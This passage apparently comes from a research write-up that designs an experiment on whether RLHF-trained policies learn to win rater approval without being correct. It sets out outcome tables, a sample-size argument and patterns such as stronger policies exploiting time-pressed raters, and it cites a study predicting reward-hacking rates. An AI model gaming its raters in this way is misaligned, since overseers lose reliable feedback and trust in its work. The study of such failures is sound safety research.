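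The illustrative experiment needs a similar margin because the judge account predicts that the policy has no effect. Ten percentage points is a reasonable start, since the sample-size calculation uses the same difference. The outcome is the rise in the false-positive rate during training. The policy effect is the rise for the largest policy minus the rise for the smallest, averaged over all raters. The rater effect is the rise under the least-equipped raters minus the rise under the best-equipped, averaged over all policies. Each effect has a 90% interval based on differences between runs.

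| Policy effect | Rater effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Interval above +10 | Interval above +10 | Gap account |
| Interval between −10 and +10 | Interval above +10 | Judge account |
| Interval below −10 | Any result | Optimists: able policies earn approval honestly |
| Interval above +10 | Interval between −10 and +10 | None: only the policy matters |
| Interval between −10 and +10 | Interval between −10 and +10 | None: neither matters much |
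| Any other combination | | None: inconclusive |

The result in the first row is necessary for the gap account but does not prove it, because model and rater ability have no common scale. No row counts unless approval has risen faster than correctness, since the false-positive rate can rise without exploitation. The experimenters should also withhold a verdict if training on the gold label does not improve the policies, or if the best-equipped raters are no better than the others before training.

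The result could well be inconclusive. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points and raters supply about 100 independent judgments per run, 72 runs give an interval of about 4.5 points on either side of the estimated policy effect. This is narrow enough to support any of the first three rows if the true effect is clear. The smaller version, with 24 runs, gives about 8 points on either side, which could reveal a very large policy effect but would usually be too imprecise to show that there was none. Halving the margin to 5 points would require about four times as many runs for the same reliability.

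Predictions in this form can fail, which a good test requires. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a study of using a strong verifier sparingly during training, predicted before each of 16 runs whether reward hacking would end below 2% or at 10% or more. Thirteen predictions held, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. With a single threshold, each of those three would have counted as a clear success or failure.

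The experimenters should also write down predictions for two patterns that the averages could hide. If the problem starts only when a policy surpasses its raters, failures should increase slightly between the first two policies and sharply between the second and third, with the largest increase among raters whom the third policy has clearly surpassed. If raters instead lack the time to examine the work, a stronger policy should exploit people with five minutes much more than people with fifteen, even among professionals. The second pattern would still be a problem for feedback training, but developers could address it by paying for more rater time.
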